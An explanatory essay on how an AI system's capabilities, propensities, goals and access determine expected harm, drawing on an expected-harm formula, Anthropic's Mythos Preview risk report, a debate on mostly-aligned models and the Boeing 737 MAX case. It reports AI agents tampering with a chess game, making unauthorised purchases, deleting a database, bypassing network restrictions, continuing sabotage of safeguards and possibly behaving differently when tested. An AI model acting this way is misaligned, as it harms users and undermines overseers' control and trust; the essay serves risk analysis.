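# How an AI system's capabilities and its goals determine how much harm it could do

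## The question and the terms it needs

The harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do depends on what it can do, what people give it access to, and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers, regulators and developers mostly accept that all three matter, but they disagree about which one determines how much harm a system could do, and so about whether to focus on limiting what systems can do, shaping their goals, or keeping them away from anything important.

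A chess program built only to win picks legal moves and affects nothing except the position on the board. However strong it becomes, the worst it can do to anyone is beat them. A general-purpose AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. If such an agent had the same goal and was connected to the internet, it could still play legal moves, but it could also copy them from a stronger program or break into the computer running its opponent.

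Researchers have tested a low-stakes version of the second case. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in current models, describes an experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues instructed agents built on large language models to win against a chess engine. Some agents that were losing tampered with the game and disabled their opponent to force a win.

The program and the agent have the same goal, so the goal alone cannot explain the difference. But they also differ in the breadth of their skill and in their connection to the outside world. Connecting the chess program to the internet would change nothing, because no part of it can use a network. The general agent would only play chess if it were sealed in a machine that accepts only chess moves. A slightly different goal, such as winning by legal moves only, might also have kept the agent playing chess, even with its connection.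 Separating these influences requires a few terms that everyday speech tends to blur.

### Capability, propensity and goal

A capability is something a system can do when it tries, under good conditions. A locksmith who can open any front door in the street within five minutes has that capability even when not working. According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, good conditions include enough resources and testers who know how to draw out the best performance. A capability is therefore an upper limit on what a system can manage, and the system may do much less in ordinary use.

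A propensity is how often a system behaves in a certain way in a given kind of situation. One example is how often the locksmith opens a door without asking for proof of address, which may differ a great deal between two equally skilled locksmiths. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction.

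The distinction matters because a system can fail people even when it has all the skills it needs. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased towards one gender or age group. It regularly produces an unfair allocation even though it could produce the best one.

Their paper also shows that the two behave differently as quantities. Exam statistics usually treat the chance of success on a task as something that only rises with capability:

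P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test taker's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds improve around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which it helps, and A scales the peak to 1. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so both do worse than a moderately cautious system. In this model, more of a propensity can make a system do worse, even if the propensity sounds desirable, as caution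 does, whereas more capability never does.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour serves to bring about, whether a person supplied it or the system acquired it in training. The locksmith's goal is to get the customer back into the flat. We can measure a propensity by counting how often the behaviour occurs, but we have to infer a goal from a pattern of behaviour, and different goals can produce the same pattern. A propensity also need not serve a goal. For example, a model may invent a reference without pursuing any outcome. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appears among the *AI Act Documents*, lists a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, as a propensity, alongside "misalignment with human intent" and harmful resistance to changes of goal.

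Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues, or how it pursues it, and what its developers and users intend. The mismatch can take quite different forms. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which borrows its structure partly from criminology, distinguishes five misaligned motives:

- curiosity that goes beyond what people authorised
- self-preservation
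- power-seeking
- favouritism towards AI
- sycophancy, which is seeking approval at the expense of truth

Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that the system may then be working exactly as its designers planned.

### Affordance, permission and access

An affordance is a resource or opening that lets a system affect the world. The locksmith's affordances are a set of picks and a door to use them on. An AI system's might include an email account, a web browser or a bank account. A system that writes excellent fraudulent emails but has no way to send them cannot use that capability on its own.

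A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance without asking first, like a customer's standing instruction to let the cleaner in whenever she forgets her key. A system can have either one without the other. Stix and colleagues describe a system that can open and read a social media site but lacks permission to post, and another that has permission to post but can't open the site. Withholding permission through an instruction alone is a weaker restriction than removing the affordance, because the system can still act. Stix and colleagues also mention a real case in which Operator, an OpenAI agent, had a way to pay and bought something without permission. Its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, and OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything.

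A system's access consists of its affordances and its permissions. To have access to a flat, the locksmith needs picks, a door to use them on and the customer's consent.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer adds to stop harmful use of a model. They change a system's outputs but leave its underlying capability largely unchanged, so the European code in the *AI Act Documents* requires developers to give evaluation teams the versions with the fewest safeguards. The code has separate lists of fourteen capabilities, ten propensities, and thirteen affordances and other sources of risk. The last list includes the number of users and the level of human oversight, which are not strictly affordances.

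### Narrow systems and narrow goals

People apply the word "narrow" to both systems and goals, which causes confusion. A narrow system, such as the chess program, does one kind of task and cannot apply its skill to others. A narrow goal is limited to one task, and both broad and narrow systems can have one. The internet-connected agent is a broad system, but its goal is as narrow as the chess program's.

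In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this to an extreme with an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi indefinitely. A system far cleverer than any human could have such a goal. Both goals are narrow, but only the first can ever be completed, because pi has infinitely many digits.

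### What "scale of harm" means

The scale of a harm depends on how many people it affects, how badly, and how hard the damage is to stop. Stix and colleagues combine the number of people and the degree of injury into "severity", and call the difficulty of stopping the damage "persistence". Stopping the damage includes both keeping the system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set going. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes midway, which does not require standing the fallen ones up again. The European code also accounts for repair, listing damage that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that contribute to a systemic risk.

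To quantify the idea, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate losses in dollars. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the figure for human extinction. On their logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, the threshold for a national-level event in the United States, about $1.4 billion, is 62. The 38 points above it cover a nearly 400,000-fold increase in losses. Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, and the other eight fall between the threshold and extinction.

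These scenarios come from the literature, and their harms are rough calculations, so they show what writers have worried about, not what is likely. The team also used a single estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a disaster that is severe but easy to stop, or a minor harm that nobody can stop. Real incidents have been much less severe. The team judges that neither the Operator purchase nor a coding agent's deletion of an entire production database, against explicit instructions, reaches the national line.

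The scale of harm is separate from how often it occurs. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, which Grey and Segerie cite as evidence of individual and local risks. These cases show that AI systems do harm people, but they do not show how severe a future incident could be. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and "existential" for harm that does not allow recovery.

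### Why capability and goals can vary separately

The question would lose much of its point if every sufficiently intelligent system ended up pursuing the same goals. We could then infer a system's goals from its capability, and it would make no sense to ask which of the two caused the harm.

The orthogonality thesis denies this. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis depends heavily on that definition, because a search for the best plan can serve any end.

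One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom gives several answers. One relies on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume is wrong, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. The essay *the domain of orthogonality* rejects this defence and argues that if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, they rule out a large share of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals. Someone who doubts that moral truths exist, or that understanding them is enough to make an agent act, has no reason to rule out any of these combinations.

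A later paper, *arguing orthogonality published form*, defends a narrower version. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physical machines. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Finally, it argues that the same is true of any superintelligence people could build, directly or indirectly.

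Bostrom acknowledges limits to his thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More important in practice, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy they are to build. One training process usually produces both a system's abilities and its goals, so the two may well be correlated in the systems that companies make.

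Comparing the effects of capability and goals requires only that systems of similar ability can pursue different goals, not that the full thesis is true. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer modest evidence for this. They pushed the tendencies of six families of language models, including their appetite for risk, in opposite directions, and found that models with similar capabilities then differed predictably in how they performed. An appetite for risk is very different from a final goal, but the experiment does show behaviour changing while ability stays roughly the same.

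Bostrom's paper pairs orthogonality with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, the claim that a few intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal.

### Three positions

Few people think that a single factor is enough to produce harm. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* ties risk to a model's capabilities and reach, and lists autonomy and access to tools as further influences. *SysAdmin* treats loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and propensities to use them to take control. The dispute is about which factor determines how large the harm gets.

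One position is that an AI system's capability determines how dangerous it is. Grey and Segerie write that "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) looks at capabilities first, partly because whether safety measures suffice depends on how capable the system is. Capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protections, are based on the same reasoning.

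Others hold that a system's goals determine how dangerous it is. On this view, a very capable system does little damage while it pursues what people intend, but each new ability lets it do more harm once it pursues something else. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* quotes the International AI Safety Report as saying that loss of control becomes more likely if systems have goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. This is consistent with the view, though it concerns how likely loss of control is rather than how much harm it would do.

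The remaining position is that access determines how dangerous a system is, since a system can damage only what it can reach. Stix and colleagues compare the world to a powder keg once it has given highly capable systems broad access, and they compare misalignment and ordinary malfunction to a spark. They recommend restricting affordances and permissions now, because researchers have not yet agreed on which capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control, or at what level.

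## How attempts, success and damage combine into expected harm

Capability, access and goals all appear in a simple formula for the harm that a system can be expected to do:

expected harm = number of runs × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × damage if it succeeds

A run is one task that a system carries out from start to finish, such as fixing a bug in a program or booking a flight. Expected harm is an average, in the same way that a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $10, even though the actual loss is either $0 or $1,000.

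An AI system's goals mainly affect how likely it is to attempt something harmful, while its capabilities and access mainly affect whether the attempt succeeds and how much damage it does. For example, a dishonest locksmith is more likely than an honest one to try a stranger's door, but skill and tools determine whether the door opens, and what lies behind it determines how much the owner loses. The number of runs depends mostly on how many people use the system and how often.

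"Attempt" has a loose meaning here. It covers a system that tries to do damage and one that takes a dangerous shortcut to a harmless goal, such as freeing up space by deleting files its user needs. Plain accidents fit less well, because the system never tries to do the thing that causes the harm.

The factors are also somewhat linked. A system that wanted to cause a disaster would choose damaging targets that a careless system would hit only by chance, so its goal would increase the damage as well as the number of attempts. A system that weighed its chances of success and failure might attempt nothing until it was capable enough to succeed.

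### Two imaginary models

Suppose two models each complete a million runs. Model A attempts something harmful once in 1,000 runs and succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and each success causes $10,000 in damage. Model B makes an attempt only once in 10,000 runs, but it is more capable, so it succeeds half the time and each success causes $1 million in damage.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
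| Attempts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% |
| Successes | 50 | 50 |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $50,000,000 |

Model B misbehaves a tenth as often as Model A but does a hundred times as much total damage. Its success rate is ten times higher, so both models succeed 50 times. The totals differ only because each of Model B's successes does a hundred times as much damage.

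The developer could bring B's total down to A's by cutting attempts from one in 10,000 runs to one in a million. Keeping B away from anything worth more than $10,000 would achieve the same result without changing its behaviour.

These figures are invented, and different ones could make B the safer system. A tenfold fall in attempts lowers expected harm if the success rate multiplied by the damage rises less than tenfold, but in this example it rises a thousandfold. The formula alone therefore does not show that more capable systems are more dangerous. That depends on whether attempts fall faster than the success rate multiplied by the damage rises.

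### Capability times intent

Defence analysts were multiplying capability by intent long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the habit to "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma", a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer. Singer held that perceived threat equals estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. One government can therefore stop feeling threatened by another if the other loses its weapons or no longer intends harm.

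Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended when the Soviet Union fell and the intent disappeared. He describes the threat as reduced to zero, which seems too strong, because Russia inherited a huge nuclear arsenal and a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build an arsenal. But the episode shows how far a perceived threat can fall while the weapons remain.

The AI version of Singer's formula has four terms instead of two. Singer's "capability" covers both the chance of success and the damage. Singer didn't need to count runs, because the superpowers were worried about a single war. A popular AI model runs many millions of times, so attempts can happen regularly even if the chance of one in any given run is tiny.

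Singer was also describing what governments believe about each other, and those beliefs can be wrong. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis warns that deterrence can fail when two sides disagree about how much harm one could inflict or how likely it is to do so. He thinks it is generally easier to judge what would count as harm than to estimate whether anyone will carry out a threat. AI developers have a similar difficulty because they must also estimate each factor.

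### The European list of risk sources

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same ingredients without multiplying them. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines a source of systemic risk as any factor that might give rise to such a risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Developers must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
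- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that in doing so they have to consider propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. The law firm BCLP highlights two of the capabilities listed in the code, offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and two of the propensities, "lawlessness" and unreliable performance.

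The three lists correspond fairly well to the formula. Propensities affect the chance of an attempt, while capabilities and affordances affect success and damage. The number of users, which the code groups with affordances, roughly corresponds to the number of runs. Unreliable performance fits the formula less well, because an unreliable system can do harm without attempting to.

The three lists also apply to comparisons between models. Under the code, a developer may treat two models as similar only on the assumption that their capabilities, propensities and affordances are all materially alike.

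The AI Act, the law behind the code, defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A weak model therefore falls outside the definition, no matter how often its propensities lead it to misbehave.

### Two questions about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the same reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to a limited group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that a model can cause harm in the ways under study only if it attempts a harmful action and the action succeeds. The company therefore assessed these two conditions separately. To judge whether the model would attempt harm, Anthropic used an audit of the model's behaviour, training records, early use inside the company and experience with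 older models. To judge whether an attempt would succeed, it examined how well its monitoring and security would catch and stop one.

The harms Anthropic considered are mostly indirect. Its six pathways include a model that deliberately underperforms on safety research, one that plants back doors in code to help later misaligned models, and one that copies itself out of the company's control and operates on its own. Anthropic excluded honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. It focused on actions that could greatly raise the chance of major harm from later, more powerful systems, and did not estimate the damage in dollars. Its example of a very large increase was raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half.

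Restricted access did little to lower the estimate. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview widely inside the company as an autonomous agent. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of what Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic could not rule out any of the six pathways based on the model's limited access alone.

The overall rating, "very low, but higher than for previous models", is a verbal judgement, not the product of four numbers. The two assessments are also not fully independent, because both rely on tests of how well the model can act covertly. If Mythos Preview were better at hiding its behaviour than those tests showed, Anthropic would have underestimated both the chance of an attempt and the chance of success. Anthropic believed the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

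### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety test results. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". The company also believes the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released.

Anthropic compares the model to a mountain guide to explain how both can be true. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because the guide's skill leads people to hire them for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

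According to Anthropic, greater capability raises the risk in several ways. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad goal or misunderstands a request. It often solves problems by methods that an average user finds less intuitive, so casual supervision catches less. It can also be useful with more autonomy and more powerful tools, which gives people a reason to watch it less closely. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the short answer that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. This answer covers the damage but omits the weaker supervision, which makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

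Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful. During training, the model sometimes bypassed network restrictions to download data that would shortcut its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly one attempt in five worked.

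On every test that isolated the model's propensities, Anthropic found that all the versions it had used appeared to pose less risk than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. But the automated audits could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred, and Anthropic did not know how risky the early versions were when it first used them.

When external evaluators started Mythos Preview off with a record of itself sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. "Best-aligned" therefore describes a model's overall behaviour across many tests, which can improve even if the model gets worse in a few situations that matter.

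Behaviour also does not improve with every release. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse in tests than Mythos Preview, though better than most earlier Claude models.

### When one factor changes the others

Multiplying the factors is sound as long as the success rate and the damage are those of the attempts and successes that actually occur. Mistakes arise when someone changes one factor and assumes the others will stay the same.

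Anthropic reports that early users of Mythos Preview inside the company found it more reliable than its predecessors, so they came to use it quite broadly, often with more powerful affordances and less human involvement. This meant more runs and fewer checks. If a company halves the rate of attempts per run but triples the number of runs, expected harm rises by half even if nothing else changes.

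The factors can also vary together from one run to the next. Suppose a model does 990,000 runs on unimportant files, where a successful attempt causes $1,000 of damage, and 10,000 runs on a bank's payment system, where a successful attempt causes $10 million. It makes 100 attempts, and half succeed. The loss is $50,000 if all the attempts involve unimportant files and $500 million if they all involve the payment system. The overall rate of attempts is one in 10,000 in both cases.

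In its risk report, Anthropic treats it as a real possibility that a particular context might reliably trigger an otherwise rare misaligned action and also happen to offer a good opportunity to do damage. The company expects such coincidences to be rare, but a single rate averaged over all of a model's work cannot show whether they are.

### Rare disasters

Many modest losses and one enormous loss can produce the same expected harm. Suppose each deployment of a hypothetical Model C consists of a million runs. Out of every 100 deployments, 99 do no damage and one causes a $5 billion disaster. Model C's expected harm per deployment is $50 million, the same as Model B's.

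An insurer could plan for B's losses, which will usually fall between about $36 million and $64 million if B's attempts are independent. C would probably cause no losses until the disaster happened, so anyone who judged by past losses would call it the safest of the three models.

When a possible loss is extreme, the expected harm may depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Stix and colleagues priced human extinction at $550 trillion. At that price, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction would add $55 million to Model B's expected harm, more than all its other damage. No test could confirm or rule out a chance that small. Expected harm is also an average over many repetitions, which means little for a loss that could happen only once.

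Regulators can respond to the severity of a harm, regardless of how often it occurs. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

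The code also asks developers to report relevant patterns in near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. These reports help to separate the factors, because a failed attempt is direct evidence of how often attempts occur, even if it causes no damage and so never appears in a record of losses.

### Zero attempts and zero ability

If any factor is zero, the expected harm is zero. A system that never attempts harm would be safe however capable it was, at least leaving accidents aside. So would a system that could not affect anything, whatever its goals. But this holds only if the factor really is zero, and a test that finds no harmful attempts or capabilities does not prove that there are none.

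Testers who ran Model B 10,000 times would expect to see one attempt but would have about a 37% chance of seeing none. Even after a million runs without an attempt, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true attempt rate was below about three in a million. At B's success rate and cost per success, an attempt rate of three in a million would still produce $1.5 million of expected harm over a million runs, and $1.5 billion over a billion runs.

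That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Anthropic found signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested. The Anthropic risk report also raises the possibility that a model could decide it cannot risk getting caught and do nothing noticeably wrong for many months after its release. The company thinks models no more capable than Opus 4.6 are very unlikely to manage this without an earlier failure giving them away. It has less evidence that this is true of Mythos Preview, which was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases.

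Anthropic searched transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, for cover-ups by Mythos Preview. It found clear cases at a rate below one in a million for earlier versions and none for the final version. Anthropic still does not describe the wider problem of reckless actions as solved, and it writes that the propensities behind them "do not appear to be completely absent".

Failed capability tests should be interpreted with the same caution. In external tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. It also failed to find a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed computing environment. But its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

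### Models that almost always behave well

*Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) is a short exchange, published by Rohan Subramani in November 2026, about how much to worry about a model that misbehaves only very rarely. Subramani is about 90% confident that, on the vast majority of inputs, today's systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend. If that is right, Subramani thinks it about 80% likely to remain true up to the first superintelligent systems, which gives a probability of about 72% that both hold.

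Subramani's more controversial claim is that misalignment would carry more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe even if people only ever built systems like these, because of what those systems would do on the tiny minority of remaining inputs. Subramani sees a 20% chance of changing their mind about this within six months.

Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, and attributed most of the risk to systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. In Cotton-Barratt's view, systems that only rarely have bad goals matter because they make it considerably more likely that the world ends up with consistently bad ones. The rarely bad systems would account for more than half of the risk if they more than doubled it. Cotton-Barratt guessed, without much confidence, that they do not.

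Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about today's systems would also be true of human slaves. Enslaved people may do what others demand of them almost all the time while wanting something entirely different. Similarly, an AI system could behave well on nearly every input while always holding a different goal that it rarely has a chance to act on. Someone who observed only its behaviour could mistake the kind of system that worries Cotton-Barratt for the kind that worries Subramani.

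A good opinion of current models does not settle how much harm to expect from future ones either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

The formula supports part of Subramani's argument. A system that lapses in one run out of ten million will still lapse about 100 times in a billion runs. But those lapses can cause a catastrophe only if one does enormous damage by itself or several build on each other. In April 2026 Anthropic saw no reason to think that misbehaviour limited to certain contexts would be strategic, covert or consistent, so it did not expect such misbehaviour to pose a risk of significant harm at the capability levels of the time. Multiplying by the number of runs also doesn't account for a system with a lasting goal, which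 can use what it gained in one run to do more in the next.

Cotton-Barratt therefore seems to have the stronger argument as long as no single run can do irreversible damage. Subramani's claim becomes more plausible as developers build more capable systems and give them more access.

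## What developers let a system reach and do

Developers can change what a system is able to affect without retraining it or giving it a new goal. They can connect it to a network or cut it off, let it act alone or require approval first, and use it where a mistake wastes a few minutes or where it kills people. One of the best-documented examples comes from aviation and involves software too simple for its intelligence to explain the harm.

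### Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a small part of the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Its aim, which stayed the same throughout development, was to make the MAX handle like the older model as it approached a stall.

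Boeing gave the 737 MAX's MCAS software more control over the stabiliser during development. It first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and let it act only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the force of the manoeuvre were unusually high. MCAS could then move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed similar handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, roughly four times the old one. It also dropped the force condition, because slow flight does not produce such forces. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) traces this history in *The Design,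 Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the whole flight. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) describes two consecutive flights of a Lion Air 737 MAX with the same faulty sensor. On 28 October 2018, the aircraft left Bali with the newly fitted sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The MCAS software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta. The next morning, another crew took off and did not use the switches. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people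 on board died.

The software, its aim and the false reading were the same on both flights, but only the first crew cut off the access that made the software dangerous.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. According to Ethiopian investigators, this crew did cut the power to the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Withdrawing a system's access helps only if someone does it while the damage can still be reversed.

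Greater authority was one of several causes. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated sensor and pilots' manuals that did not mention MCAS. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a failed sensor, which set off several other alarms at once and made the problem much harder to recognise.

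### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend looking for this sort of danger before a system goes into use by examining where the system will work, then what it can use there, and finally what it may do without asking.

A system's deployment context is the environment it works in and what it is used for. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the same army choose targets share an environment, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction would probably do severe damage, and one failure can quickly set off others because the situation is so complex or leaves so little time to respond. They list critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself as candidates. A passenger jet just after take-off would also qualify.

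A high-stakes context makes a malfunction worse, but not more likely. Stix and colleagues therefore want developers and policymakers to trace how a failure could spread through connected systems, including ones that contain no AI. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

For each affordance, the developer should ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. The second question is harder, because a system that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords for a legitimate project can also give itself more computing power or wider privileges. The tools a system has partly determine how close it gets to the limit of its capabilities.

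Permissions then limit what the system may do with its remaining affordances. Each permission also reduces human oversight. A system with permission to run any code on a machine can run code without its user knowing, so Stix and colleagues recommend weighing that loss of oversight against the benefit. They also recommend repeating the whole process at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

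Suppose a power company wants an agent to forecast demand for electricity. The power grid is critical infrastructure, but forecasting is a fairly safe use of AI there. The agent needs to read meter data and weather reports, but it doesn't need a connection to the equipment that controls the supply. The company could let it send its forecast to an engineer but not act on it. If the company later lets the same agent adjust the supply automatically, a bad forecast that an engineer would have thrown out could cause a blackout.

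### Why the framework starts with access

Stix and colleagues call a framework built on capabilities and propensities "intuitive and ideal", and present their own access-based framework as a complement to it. They do not think access matters more in principle. They object to the first framework on practical grounds, because researchers disagree about nearly everything it would need.

Researchers disagree about which abilities make an AI system dangerous and what each ability consists of. The European code and the International AI Safety Report both include deception and the ability to self-replicate, but the report adds others, such as persuasion and an understanding of other minds. People also fear "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system spreads and sustains itself without human help, but some researchers doubt that a system would have to copy itself to pose that kind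 of danger.

There is also no agreed level at which an AI system's capabilities become dangerous. To judge when AI might automate AI research, Anthropic asked in 2025 whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind asked whether a model had already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A model could meet one of these tests but not the other, and neither company defined its test in terms of loss of control. Several moderate abilities might also be dangerous together, and separate thresholds for each ability would miss this.

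A company can list an agent's tools and permissions today without settling any of this. But the framework still depends partly on capability, because working out every action that a tool or permission could enable requires some idea of what the system can do with it. A weak model can use a web browser to read pages, whereas a model that is good at hacking might use it to take over a server. The dangers can therefore grow with each new model even if the tools stay the same.

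### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues sort the possible consequences into three degrees by severity and persistence. The mildest is "deviation", in which a system briefly departs from what people want and they can stop it at little or no cost. Operator's unauthorised purchase and the deleted production database are both examples. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, though they think some may be early warnings of it.

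"Bounded loss of control" causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline despite the AI's resistance, but recovery takes a long time.

The most extreme degree is "strict loss of control", where the damage is total and permanent, as it would be in human extinction.

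The boundaries between degrees are approximate, and an event can grow from one degree into the next. It may be hard to tell when control was lost, since a system could be on course for a disaster long before any damage appears. Access affects both measurements behind the scale, because a system with few connections can harm fewer people, and people can usually stop it sooner. The two Lion Air flights also differed in both harm and whether the crew stopped the fault. The first crew ended it with a pair of switches, but on the second flight the same fault killed everyone aboard.

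### Least privilege

Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, to permissions. Under this principle, a person or program gets only the access that the task requires. For example, a locksmith repairing one flat's front door should get the key to that flat, not the master key to the building, and should return it afterwards.

An AI agent that checks invoices against orders needs to read two folders. It does not need to change the files, send email or make payments. It can report any errors it finds, and a person can decide whether to pay. If an agent with only this access misreads an invoice, or a fraudster hides instructions in one, the worst likely result is a bad report. The same mistake by an agent with access to the company's bank account could cost the company all the money in it.

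Boeing's redesign of MCAS similarly limited what the system could do without changing its aim. The US Federal Aviation Administration let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shut MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

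The redesign also shows a weakness of least privilege, the rule that a system should get only the access its task needs. Boeing had raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because slow flight seemed to require it, so the rule might well have allowed the increase. It would have been a better argument against letting the software act repeatedly on readings from a single sensor. Some tasks need dangerous access, and then the protection has to come from checks on how the system uses it.

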